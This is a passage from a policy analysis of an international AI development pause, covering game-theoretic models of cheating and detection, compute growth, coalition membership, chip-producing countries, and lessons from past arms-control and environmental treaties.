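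At that rate, research speed is 2.37 times its original level by month 53.1. Over the next 6.89 months, a secret project would do the equivalent of 7.29 months' work at the month-53.1 speed. Multiplying 2.37 by 7.29 gives the required 17.3 months of work at the original speed, which confirms the result.

| Time for compute to double | Growth in compute over five years | Last date the pause can hold |
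|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1,024-fold | Month 12.4 |
| 9 months | 102-fold | Month 20.4 |
| 12 months | 32-fold | Month 28.4 |
| 18 months | 10-fold | Month 44.3 |
| 21.3 months | 7-fold | The full five years |

Compute currently grows much faster than this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which matches Gan's six-month doubling. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, doubling about every seven and a half months. New capacity, which grows 2.5-fold a year as mentioned earlier, doubles about every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

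Plan A would slow growth, but probably not enough to pass this test. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* says that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The later growth is close to one doubling a year, which would let a pause between equals hold for a little over two years. Rodriguez and Cox add that the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved alignment, so the time available to a cheat could keep shrinking well after 2040. They also describe the plan's tradable compute permits, which would slow economic growth. Governments could use the same permits to slow compute growth further.

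The test may be too harsh on Plan A, because it assumes that a secret project could be as large as an open one. A state whose data centres are all under inspection might only be able to hide a small fraction of its chips. With compute doubling every six months, a five-year pause between equals could hold if a secret project never had more than about 0.9 percent of the chips that a full-speed programme would use. If compute doubled only once a year, the limit would be about 24 percent, which would make the inspectors' job far easier. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about 5 percent of the world's frontier chips could stay unaccounted for, which suggests that inspectors could not yet rely on tracing chips if growth stayed fast.

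A pause could also start earlier, when systems are further from being dangerous. *AI breakout time* proposes setting the pause threshold by how long a breakout would take, instead of by a fixed level of capability or compute. In Gan's terms, this would mean choosing the response window first and then finding a capability limit that provides it.

### The case for letting compute grow

Extra compute would be useful during a pause. Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a laboratory that resumes development a year late can match its original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. A treaty that limited chip purchases would reduce the compute available for that research.

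Faster development after a pause can even reduce risk in his model, because the laboratory spends less time operating each dangerous system. If safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would still lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. Starting the same pause after month 12.8 would raise the probability, because the laboratory would spend the year operating a more dangerous system. Both results depend on the assumption, questioned earlier, that rushing an advance does not make it more dangerous.

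Forethought worries about the effect of a large stock of chips if the agreement collapsed. Plan A stops software progress just before AI could rapidly improve itself, but lets compute keep growing. The extra chips could help with safety research, but they would also make any uncontrolled burst of progress much faster. A designer who expects the pause to end on schedule might accept this danger for the sake of the research, but one who thinks a collapse is as likely as not should probably want far fewer new chips.

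### How the missing pieces could change the result

Gan has no evidence for how much governments value strategic control, so he chooses the payoffs. With his other inputs unchanged, the pause could hold only until about month 14 if sole control were worth 5 instead of 4, and until about month 30 if it were worth 3.

He also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by passing the leader's frozen level, even if the leader could later regain first place. In one simulation, a follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, but the leader reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. If only reaching that level first mattered, this breakout would not threaten the leader, and the shrinking window would be much less of a problem.

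Each review in the game is a one-off, so the states have no later cooperation to lose. Gan expects that repeated renewal could make agreement easier, for the same reason that a valuable future deters cheating in Harstad's models. But a fixed final date would weaken that effect, and each renewal would give the states another chance to bargain for better terms.

The estimate also depends on compute growth, which a real pause could speed up or slow down. Companies with no larger models to train might buy fewer chips, which would lengthen the response window, while a government preparing for the end of the pause might buy more. The date would then depend partly on the treaty's limits on chip purchases.

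Several other simplifications make the dates too late. Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that restarting fully restores a fair race, and that no catastrophe can happen before cheating is detected. He also ignores discounting, although a later penalty deters an impatient government less. The cost of monitoring includes only the resources used, not the military secrets inspectors might learn. The game also keeps this cost fixed for the whole pause, although better inspection technology could lower it and make the pause hold longer.

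### Races and temporary deterrence in other models

Gan's game gives a race the same 40 percent risk no matter how close the rivals are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that closeness can greatly affect the risk. In their model, each state gives up some speed to make its technology safer, and the winner's technology may cause a disaster that harms both. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to bring victory.

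The model's most extreme case assumes that the better performer always wins and each state knows the other's ability. The leader's chance of avoiding disaster then equals its lead in ability divided by the loss a state suffers when its rival wins, capped at 1. If that loss is 0.9, a lead of 0.45 leaves a 50 percent risk of disaster, while a lead of 0.09 leaves a 90 percent risk. Near-equal rivals would therefore face the most dangerous race in this model and the shortest response window in Gan's. They have the most to gain from a pause, but their threat to restart would be the least believable.

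Inspections can change this risk by showing each side how far ahead or behind it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness about abilities makes a race safer unless small leads are very decisive. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile forces, and the United States responded with a rapid build-up because it thought it was far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have calmed that race. But if inspections showed that two AI programmes were almost level, and both governments thought the winner would take everything, openness could make the collapse of a pause more dangerous.

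Poor monitoring can also stop a pause from beginning. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that would stop developing a dangerous technology if and only if their rivals did. When they cannot see clearly whether others have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that its rivals will give up first. States might behave similarly, though they have inspectors and treaties that competing companies usually lack.

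Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that governments should be so tempted to cheat. They start from a prisoners' dilemma in which a state gets 4 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint. They then lower the value of racing alone to 3, because a country that builds the most advanced AI first might lose control of it or fail to dominate its rivals. A state that expects the other to show restraint then gains nothing by racing. They intend the numbers only as rankings, but the same kind of change would remove the need for monitoring in Gan's game if sole control were worth 2 instead of 4 and his other inputs stayed the same. However, a treaty has to deter governments that believe a lead would be decisive, whether or not they are right.

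Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also examine a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues for states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. They conclude that this could slow AI but probably not stop it permanently. Better algorithms and hardware would eventually let developers advance without the large data centres that make easy targets. If defences against sabotage also improved, missile strikes might be the only threat left, and they would risk nuclear escalation.

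Their time limit has a different cause from Gan's, which arises because chips accumulate while the computation required stays the same. A freeze on chip purchases would remove Gan's limit but not theirs. If better algorithms help a secret project as much as extra chips would, a complete freeze would still fail the five-year test once algorithms improved by more than about 1.5-fold a year. The low end of Epoch AI's range for recent progress is twofold a year. A five-year pause between equals would therefore probably need to restrict research on algorithms as well, unless progress slowed sharply once large training runs stopped.

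## Deciding who must join

Even if the United States and China kept a pause perfectly, a third country could continue developing frontier AI and eventually overtake them. Bringing every country into the treaty would address this, but a country that benefits from others' restraint whether or not it signs has a reason to stay out. In the simplest economic models, this incentive keeps the membership of voluntary agreements very small.

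### Why only three countries join

Economists usually model membership in two stages. Each country first decides whether to join. The members then choose the terms that are best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. The agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

Harstad works out the result for the payoffs used earlier to study monitoring. A country's effort of x lowers its own payoff by bx²/2 and raises every other country's by cx, so m members do best together when each exerts effort (m − 1)c/b.

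Each member then gets (m − 1)²c²/(2b). If one leaves, it makes no effort, and each remaining member reduces its effort to (m − 2)c/b because it no longer takes the departed country's interests into account. The country that left gets (m − 1)(m − 2)c²/b. Staying is at least as good only if (m − 1)/2 ≥ m − 2, so the agreement can have at most three members.

| Members | Effort by each, as a multiple of c/b | Payoff from staying, as a multiple of c²/b | Payoff from leaving |
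|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 9 | 40.5 | 72 |

Greater harm or less burdensome restraint would not help, because both payoffs would grow in the same proportion. In a world of ten countries, a three-member agreement would achieve only about 12 percent of the gains from full cooperation. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) attributes this "grim result" to free riding, which means benefiting from other countries' efforts without contributing.

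Real treaties are much larger. The average environmental agreement has 25 members, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. Some may be large because they require little of their members. Countries may also stay because they expect others to follow if they leave. In the example, an agreement of five is stable if each member knows that its departure would leave an unstable group of four, which would shrink to three. The first country to leave would then get 6, less than the 8 it gets by staying. By the same reasoning, agreements of eight, 13 or 20 countries can be stable if countries that leave cannot return.

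### Length as an inducement

Letting members choose a treaty's length can make a much larger agreement stable. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) adds clean technology and treaty length to the membership model. Members agree on emissions caps and how long the caps last, but each decides for itself how much to invest in clean technology.

Suppose ten countries expect to sign a permanent treaty, but one stays out. The other nine could sign a permanent treaty without it, or sign for one period and wait for the tenth country to join next time. If they sign for one period, the hold-up problem returns, and each builds only a tenth of the technology it would have built under the ten-member treaty, compared with nine-tenths under a permanent nine-member treaty. The short treaty therefore leads to higher emissions, which also harm the country that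 stayed out.

This threat works only if the remaining members really would prefer the short treaty, which requires

m ≤ 1 + 1/(1 − √[(χ + δ)/(χ + 1)]).

The lost investment must also hurt the outsider enough to make joining worthwhile. If χ is greater than δ, this requires

m ≤ 3 + 2δ/(χ − δ).

Joining is worthwhile for any number of members if χ (chi) is no greater than the discount factor, δ. χ is the ratio of how steeply the cost of clean technology rises as a country builds more to how steeply the harm from using less energy rises as the country cuts back. The table gives the limits when δ is 0.9, rounded down to whole countries.

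| χ | Most members for the short treaty to be credible | Most members for joining to be worthwhile | Largest stable agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | No limit | 30 |
| 1 | 40 | 21 | 21 |
| 2 | 60 | 4 | 4 |

When clean technology is expensive, countries rely on it less, so an outsider loses little if the members stop investing. When it is very cheap, a short treaty would hurt the members too much for them to use it as a threat. The largest agreements are possible between these extremes, with up to 39 members when χ is about 0.95.

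A large agreement is possible under these conditions but not guaranteed. Agreements of two or three countries are also stable, so countries that expect a small agreement may get one. Members must also be free to choose the agreement's length after they know who has joined, as Harstad stresses in the Belfer Center's *Designing Climate Treaties*. If they set the length beforehand, or if the treaty also dictates investment, a stable agreement can again have at most three members.

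The result also depends on how long investments take. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Eichner and Kollenbach, 2023) adds a second clean technology that countries can install quickly. Countries do not underinvest in it before a negotiation, so if it is cheap enough, a short treaty does little harm and large agreements are no longer stable. For AI, developers might adapt a safe specialised system within months, while tamper-resistant chips would take years. The threat of a short treaty would be weak if members could get most of what they needed from the specialised systems.

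It would also be strange for the United States and China to make this threat over a country with little AI industry, because they would risk a new race over a member whose absence hardly mattered. The threat is more believable against a country that makes essential chips, because the treaty might not last long without that country anyway.

### Deep agreements or broad ones

Another way to attract members is to ask less of them. The Kyoto climate treaty set binding emissions cuts for a few dozen countries, while the Paris Agreement lets nearly every country choose its own pledge, subject to later reviews of progress. Under this system, called pledge and review, a country may promise somewhat more than it would do alone, because a very weak pledge could lead others to reject the deal. But the country still gives other members' interests less weight than the best treaty for the whole group would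 require.

If each member gives weight w to the others' gains, where 1 means full weight, each member's effort becomes w(m − 1)c/b. Harstad's survey gives the largest stable membership as 1 + 2/w.

| Weight on others' gains | Largest stable membership | Effort by each, as a multiple of c/b | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 2 | 42 |

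Each country does as much in the larger agreements as in the smallest one, because its effort now benefits more members. *Modesty May Pay!* (Finus and Maus, 2008) similarly finds that modest targets can make treaties more successful by attracting members, although these treaties still fall short of the best possible outcome. In an example from *Modesty Pays* (Finus, 2004), counting only 65 percent of members' climate damage raises membership from three to five. If a small, ambitious agreement already exists, outsiders join on modest terms only when total emissions fall as a result.

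Making an agreement less demanding stops helping once there are no more useful members to attract. If only five countries matter, lowering w from 0.5 to 0.25 brings in nobody and halves everyone's effort. Harstad finds that broad, shallow agreements are better when there are many important countries to attract and few are certain to join whatever the terms. Eichner and Schopf (2021), in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*, find less support for such agreements. In many of the economies they model, the Kyoto design leaves no country worse off than the Paris design and makes some better off, even though it attracts fewer members.

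AI looks more like the case where only a few countries matter. Two countries lead the field, and even in the simplest model, two or three countries can sign a fully ambitious treaty. Weakening a training cap to attract a hundred countries that train no frontier systems would lose more than it gained. Adding up countries' efforts may also be misleading, because if one unrestrained project can cause a catastrophe, extra restraint elsewhere does not make up for it.

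### When two powers are enough

The United States and China could manage without other members as long as no outsider could build a dangerous system before the two noticed and responded. The earlier formula for a rival's catch-up time gives a rough estimate of how long an outsider might need. In a hypothetical case, the two powers stop and an outsider keeps going. Each month, its own research closes a fixed share of the original gap, and ideas from the frozen frontier close a share of the remaining gap.

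| Share of original gap closed each month by own research | Months to catch up if ideas close 10% of the remaining gap a month | Months to catch up if ideas close 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 25 |
| 1% | 24 | 36 |
| 0.5% | 30 | 48 |

If the outsider would catch up in 24 months, a three-year treaty between the two powers would need new members, or some way to slow the outsider, well before two years had passed. Halving the outsider's own research by denying it chips would add about six months. Halving the spread of ideas would add 12 months, so security at American and Chinese laboratories matters as much as export controls. Doing both would double the outsider's catch-up time.

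The outsider would catch up sooner if its computing power grew or its algorithms improved. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much compute as the leader. But reaching the frozen frontier would not itself be a disaster if the two powers had stopped well short of danger. A lower cap therefore gives the two powers more time to deal with outsiders that catch up, but it also means more countries could reach the frontier.

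Scher and colleagues expect the next competitor to need a couple of years to catch up. That might be long enough for the two powers to pause briefly on their own, but not for a halt lasting decades. Scher and colleagues add that it is unclear how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence. The treaty could let its members withdraw if an outsider came too close, but withdrawal would restart the race the treaty was meant to prevent.

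A treaty between the United States and China would also have to cover their companies' work abroad. Otherwise, American developers could move training runs to data centres in allied countries, and China would have little reason to accept a pause that allowed this.

### The countries that make the chips

A few countries matter because of what they manufacture, even if they train no frontier systems. ASML is based in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, and South Korean companies are leading makers of the memory that AI chips need. If one of these countries freely supplied anyone outside the agreement, it could undo much of the restraint that the two powers had agreed to.

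Chip-making countries have a strong position in negotiations. They would lose sales under a strict treaty and could demand compensation or a say in its rules. Taiwan is a further difficulty because China claims it and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Inspectors might therefore need access to its factories through an arrangement that avoids the question of whether Taiwan is a treaty member.

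*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the main chip-producing countries already take part in American export controls, partly because of alliance politics and partly because they share American concerns about China. The paper predicts that similar motives will bring them into an agreement on secure chips. Those motives fit an American-led agreement better than one that China helps to run. To join the latter, these countries would probably need to be worried about AI itself or face pressure from both the United States and China.

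The MIRI draft would make chip supply depend on membership. Inspectors would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Transfers of chipmaking equipment, even between treaty members, would need the agreement of every member of the governing council. The council could later admit countries with special influence over AI development, which would give chipmaking countries a reason to cooperate.

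### What could draw others in

In the simple model, a member of a ten-country agreement gets 40.5 by staying and 72 by leaving. Benefits reserved for members would have to be worth 31.5 to keep it in, more than three-quarters of what it gets from the agreement itself. A real AI treaty might need much smaller benefits. Most countries train no frontier systems, so they would give up little by accepting a cap, and their main duties would be to register chips and admit inspectors.

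Access to chips is probably the strongest incentive to join because outsiders have few alternatives. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that countries would join to keep their supply, and says most assessments put domestic alternatives years or decades away. It also describes smuggling as relatively small, but the Malaysian trade data mentioned earlier suggest that this is an underestimate. The incentive would weaken further if better algorithms let outsiders manage with fewer chips.

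Governments can also withhold AI models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how the United States required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not sort users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards. The episode shows that a government can cut off access quickly, but that power might also make other countries hesitate to depend on foreign models. If membership did not guarantee reliable access, some countries might build their own systems instead. Others could download open-weight models.

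Trade offers a broader set of rewards. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies admit to their markets only AI services that meet safety standards buyers can check. Tamper-proof records of which model ran and what it did would make these checks cheaper. The proposed coalition would compete with China rather than include it. A treaty led by the United States and China could use the same rule, and it would control access to a much larger market.

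Economists disagree about how much trade can help. Finus doubts that countries would really exclude others from trade agreements for refusing to sign an environmental treaty, and notes that package deals among many countries are hard to negotiate. Harstad thinks sanctions tend to be ineffective and costly, but considers market access one of the few rewards available. In *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, he adds that the main benefit of linking trade to a treaty may be stricter terms, since members who value the trade are less likely to leave when their obligations increase. An AI treaty could use trade to keep a small group of important countries under a tight cap.

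### Starting with two or with everyone

The main argument for starting with the United States and China is that it would be faster. Two governments have fewer interests to reconcile, and these two already watch each other closely. Gan notes that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them and they share a large stake in the outcome. Scher and colleagues also expect that a coalition that included both could attract nearly every other country.

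By Harstad's reasoning, a two-power treaty should be short at first, because a long one would fix its terms before other countries had joined. The two powers could agree to extend it once the main chip-making countries joined. But because a short term encourages stockpiling, the treaty would need to limit chip purchases from the start.

The case for universal membership is that a dangerous system built anywhere could harm everyone. Scher and colleagues point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties but did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel from building nuclear weapons outside it, or North Korea from doing so after leaving. They consider one superintelligence built by a non-member as dangerous as a large nuclear war. If they are right, a treaty that covers most countries is not enough, but waiting for every country to sign would let any one of them delay the treaty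 for all the others.

Many environmental treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them, so that early members do not bear the burden alone. An AI treaty could instead require ratification by specific countries, namely the two leading powers, any country close behind them and the essential chip makers. The list would have to be short. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named countries and has never entered into force because several of them have not ratified it.

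A treaty can also have many members without imposing the same duties on all of them. Harstad suggests that willing countries could take on more than reluctant ones, which climate negotiators call common but differentiated responsibilities. Under an AI treaty, the leading powers could accept caps and intrusive inspections, chip makers could track their sales, and other countries could agree to report large data centres. Those other countries would have to accept stricter duties if they neared the frontier, and would probably demand a say in the rules before agreeing to this.

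## What the length of past treaties shows

Most international agreements have an end date. States are more likely to set one when they can't predict how an agreement will work out, which fits Harstad's view that uncertainty favours shorter terms. It is much harder to establish whether a treaty's length affects its success, because states choose the length to suit the problem.

### How often states set an end date

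Some of the best evidence comes from the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, who randomly sampled agreements between states from the United Nations' register. Her paper *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) describes 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004 on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Most have a fixed term. Her book *The Continent of International Law* (2016) gives the share as just over half for environmental agreements and more than 80 percent for economic ones. For security treaties, Michal Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* cites an earlier Koremenos study in which about half had a limited term, and those terms averaged five years.

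Koremenos studied whether uncertainty leads states to set an end date for their agreements. One team researched the background of each agreement and judged which problems the states faced. A separate team answered more than 500 questions about the agreement's text, so that neither team's answers would influence the other's. The first team rated uncertainty as high if outside events could greatly change who gained from the agreement, or if nobody knew how it would work in practice. It found high uncertainty in 60 percent of the agreements.

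Koremenos (2009), a working paper with the same title as the book, breaks down an early sample of 145 agreements. Uncertainty of this kind affected 80 percent of economic agreements, 68 percent of security agreements and fewer than half of the others. For example, when Denmark and Sweden made a 1974 agreement on pollution in the strait between them, neither country knew how much pollution there was or how much the water could take before the damage became permanent. Governments negotiating over AI would face similar gaps in knowledge.

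In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) found that states were more likely to set an end date when uncertainty was greater and when they were more averse to risk, and less likely when renegotiating would be more burdensome. Harris and Holmström's theory of private contracts predicts this pattern. The study doesn't test Harstad's claim that an approaching negotiation discourages investment, or show whether an uncertain problem calls for a term of five years or fifteen. Its sample contains only signed agreements, so it can't show how many talks failed because one side wanted a longer term than the other would accept.

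An end date is more useful if states can learn something before it arrives. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models states that are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains and find out by living under it. Renegotiation is worth less when unrelated events obscure the agreement's effects. This could be a serious problem for AI, because five years without a catastrophe might mean that the limits had worked or that the danger had been small all along.

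Fixed terms may also make it easier to reach an agreement. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. This supports Fearon's argument that states bargain harder over terms that will last longer. However, difficult subjects could also explain why some treaties are both slow to negotiate and permanent.

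### Short agreements can be serious ones

The legal scholar Julian Nyarko measured how long American agreements stayed on the official list of treaties in force. Formal treaties stayed longer than executive agreements, which do not need approval from two-thirds of the Senate, and he took this as evidence that treaties are a stronger commitment. Koremenos objects that many agreements left the list because they had expired as planned. She compares them to a hospital treatment that stops because the patient has recovered.

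Her main example is the 1962 coffee agreement, in which exporting and importing countries set export quotas to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while fast-growing African producers wanted room to expand. A fixed term let both sides sign, and new agreements changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent over that period. An AI treaty that divided computing power between countries would probably cause a similar dispute, with the leading country wanting permanent shares and rising powers wanting to renegotiate them.

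By contrast, a permanent treaty may require very little of its members. Koremenos argues that the coffee agreements changed US behavior far more than the permanent UN convention against racial discrimination did.

States usually give themselves ways out of a treaty besides an end date. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), a chapter of her book, Koremenos reports that 70 percent of the agreements let members withdraw and 19 percent contain an escape clause, which excuses a member from some duties in special circumstances. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, have no withdrawal clause, escape clause, or end date.

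Withdrawal rules vary widely. A country can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, whereas the Energy Charter Treaty continues to protect existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves (Huikuri, 2023). In the 86 agreements analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), roughly seven in ten notice periods were longer than four months. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier theoretical work suggesting that long notice periods reduce free riding, because a departing state has to keep contributing for longer and the others have more time to respond.

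### Weapons limits that expired

The rest of this section discusses the individual treaties listed in the table, because the statistics cannot show what happens as a treaty's end date approaches.

| Treaty | Took effect | Length in the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923 | Until the end of 1936, then until two years after any member gave notice | Ended in 1936 after Japan gave notice |
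| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1970 | 25 years, then a decision on extension | Permanent since 1995 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | Unlimited | Ended in 2002 when the United States left |
| START | 1994 | 15 years, with possible five-year extensions | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 2011 | 10 years, with one extension of up to five | Expired in 2026 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1989 | Unlimited | Still in force, with much stricter limits |
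| Kyoto Protocol | 2005 | Unlimited, but with targets for set periods | No targets after 2020 |
| Paris Agreement | 2016 | Unlimited, with new pledges every five years | Still in force |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and the five countries largely stopped building battleships for ten years. The treaty lasted nearly 15 years from signature, long enough to cover this pause and the first years of replacement building.

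The drafters expected technology to change, so they called for a conference after eight years to consider the effects. Before then, the naval powers began competing to build cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. In 1930 a second treaty, signed in London, limited the American, British and Japanese cruiser fleets and extended the break in battleship building to 1936.

Japan wanted a fleet as large as those of Britain and the United States, and in December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. Under the treaty's rules, one member's notice ended the limits for everyone two years later. The Japanese navy had already started designing the battleship Yamato, which exceeded 60,000 tons, and began building it in 1937. A rival that expects AI limits to end could similarly prepare by planning data centres and training runs that the agreement still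 prohibits.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) had a 15-year term and gave the United States and the Soviet Union seven years to cut their long-range nuclear forces to a combined 1,600 missiles and bombers per country. The Soviet Union collapsed five months after signing it in 1991. The treaty took effect only in December 1994, after Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on their territory.

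The United States and Russia could have extended START in 2009 but chose to replace it. The replacement, New START, did not take effect until February 2011, so inspections stopped for 14 months. A 2002 treaty still limited the number of warheads during the gap, but it had no inspections. Relations were fairly good, and neither side took advantage. A 14-month gap in an AI treaty would be longer than the 12 months Gan's follower needs to catch up.

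New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. It could be extended only once, and the two governments agreed to do so days before it would have expired in February 2021. By then the pandemic had stopped inspections, which never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American violations, but promised to respect the numerical limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did too. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, and President Trump called for a new treaty instead of an extension.

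Countries sometimes keep to an agreement's limits after it expires. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union also signed a five-year agreement that froze their numbers of missile launchers. When it ran out in 1977, both announced that they would keep to it while they negotiated the next one. The end date mattered less than whether both sides still wanted a deal. Talks on a successor were well advanced in 1977 but had barely begun in 2026.

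### From 25 years to permanence

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, while five nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The first American and Soviet drafts had no end date. Onderco describes how non-nuclear countries, especially America's European allies, resisted this. Germany feared that its industry would fall behind, and Switzerland thought nuclear science was too unpredictable for a permanent promise. An Italian delegate warned against locking future generations into an "iron corset".

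American officials had hoped that a review conference after five years would satisfy the critics, but it did not. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, though each country could leave when the term ended. The Soviet Union rejected such an easy exit. Germany wanted five to ten years, and the negotiators settled on 25. Onderco cites a historian who says they chose this figure because the nuclear age was then barely 25 years old.

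After 25 years, a majority of the members would decide whether to make the treaty permanent or extend it for one or more fixed periods. By 1995 the European allies had dropped their objections. The United States had given them military assistance and protection, and nuclear weapons had become less attractive to many of them. Koremenos treats this change as the learning in her model, in which states accepted a trial period because they did not yet know who would gain.

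Opposition to making the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in 1995 came mainly from developing countries that thought the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. These countries considered extending the treaty for successive periods instead. Under a "green-light" version, members would have to vote for each new period, while under a "red-light" version the treaty would continue unless members voted to stop it. The opponents eventually accepted a permanent treaty without a vote, in return for stronger reviews and disarmament goals.

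Critics argue that extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995 gave away the non-nuclear states' best means of putting pressure on the nuclear powers. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without an agreed final document. But permanence also removed the risk that the ban on new nuclear states would lapse in a dispute about disarmament. A middle power asked to accept AI limits might similarly fear that its own restrictions would become permanent while the United States and China never met their commitments.

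The 25-year trial also worked under conditions that an AI treaty may lack. Throughout the trial, building a bomb required scarce uranium or plutonium and large, specialised plants. Inspectors still missed a secret Iraqi programme, which was discovered in 1991, and governments responded with stronger inspections that each country could accept separately. If AI's equivalent of those plants shrank to a few racks of chips within five years, a 25-year first term would be far too long.

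### An unlimited treaty that lasted 30 years

The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Each side wanted to be sure it could retaliate after an attack, and would have built more missiles to overcome the other's defences. A short-term treaty would have offered little reassurance, because either side could have prepared a nationwide defence to deploy when the treaty expired. The two governments therefore agreed to an unlimited term with reviews every five years. Either could withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

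The United States and the Soviet Union tightened the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1974, when they cut the number of permitted defence sites from two each to one. New technology caused more difficulty. The treaty banned developing and testing space-based defences, but in 1985 the Reagan administration argued that this ban did not cover systems using new physical principles, such as lasers. The Soviet government and many members of Congress disagreed. Making the treaty permanent had not settled how it applied to weapons that hardly existed in 1972.

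The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. President Bush wanted missile defences against terrorists and smaller hostile states, and argued that the world had changed since the Soviet collapse. The treaty ended six months later, and Russia responded by abandoning START II, an agreement on deeper cuts to nuclear arsenals that had never taken effect.

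Six months' notice was tolerable in the ABM Treaty partly because missile defences take a long time to build. The United States did not place the first interceptors of its new programme in silos until 2004, and there were too few to threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. A state leaving an AI treaty might already have the chips it needed and could finish a large training run within the notice period. To prevent this, the MIRI draft would require a departing state to disable its large clusters first.

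### Permanent treaties with changing limits

Environmental treaties often set how long the treaty lasts separately from how long its limits last. In 1985, before agreeing to cut any ozone-depleting chemicals, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them mainly to research on the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, which followed two years later, has no end date, but it required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the 1990s.

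The Protocol requires expert assessments at least every four years, and members can use them to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. Members first seek consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the developing members and most of the others. The change binds every member six months after official notification, without new ratifications. Adding a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

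The Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening its limits worked quickly. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC use in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. The Protocol is the best precedent for an AI cap that has to tighten as algorithms improve, but its members had unusually good reasons to agree. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes became available, a fund helped poorer countries switch, and members restricted trade with non-members. No country expected a military advantage from continuing to use CFCs.

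The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 also has no end date, but its emissions targets covered only set periods. Developed countries had to reduce their average emissions in 2008–2012 to about 5 percent below the 1990 level. Because the targets applied to a five-year average, a cold winter or a strong economy in one year would not put a country in breach. Talks on the next targets had to begin seven years before the first ones ended, but governments agreed on them only in December 2012, the month the first period ended.

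Governments disagreed about how long the Kyoto Protocol's second period should be. Small island states wanted five years so that weak targets would not last long. The European Union wanted eight, to match its own laws and the planned start of a new global agreement in 2020. Governments chose eight and added a review in 2014 at which countries could strengthen their targets. Japan and Russia took no targets for the second period, and Canada had already left the protocol. Ratification was so slow that the amendment containing the targets took effect only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

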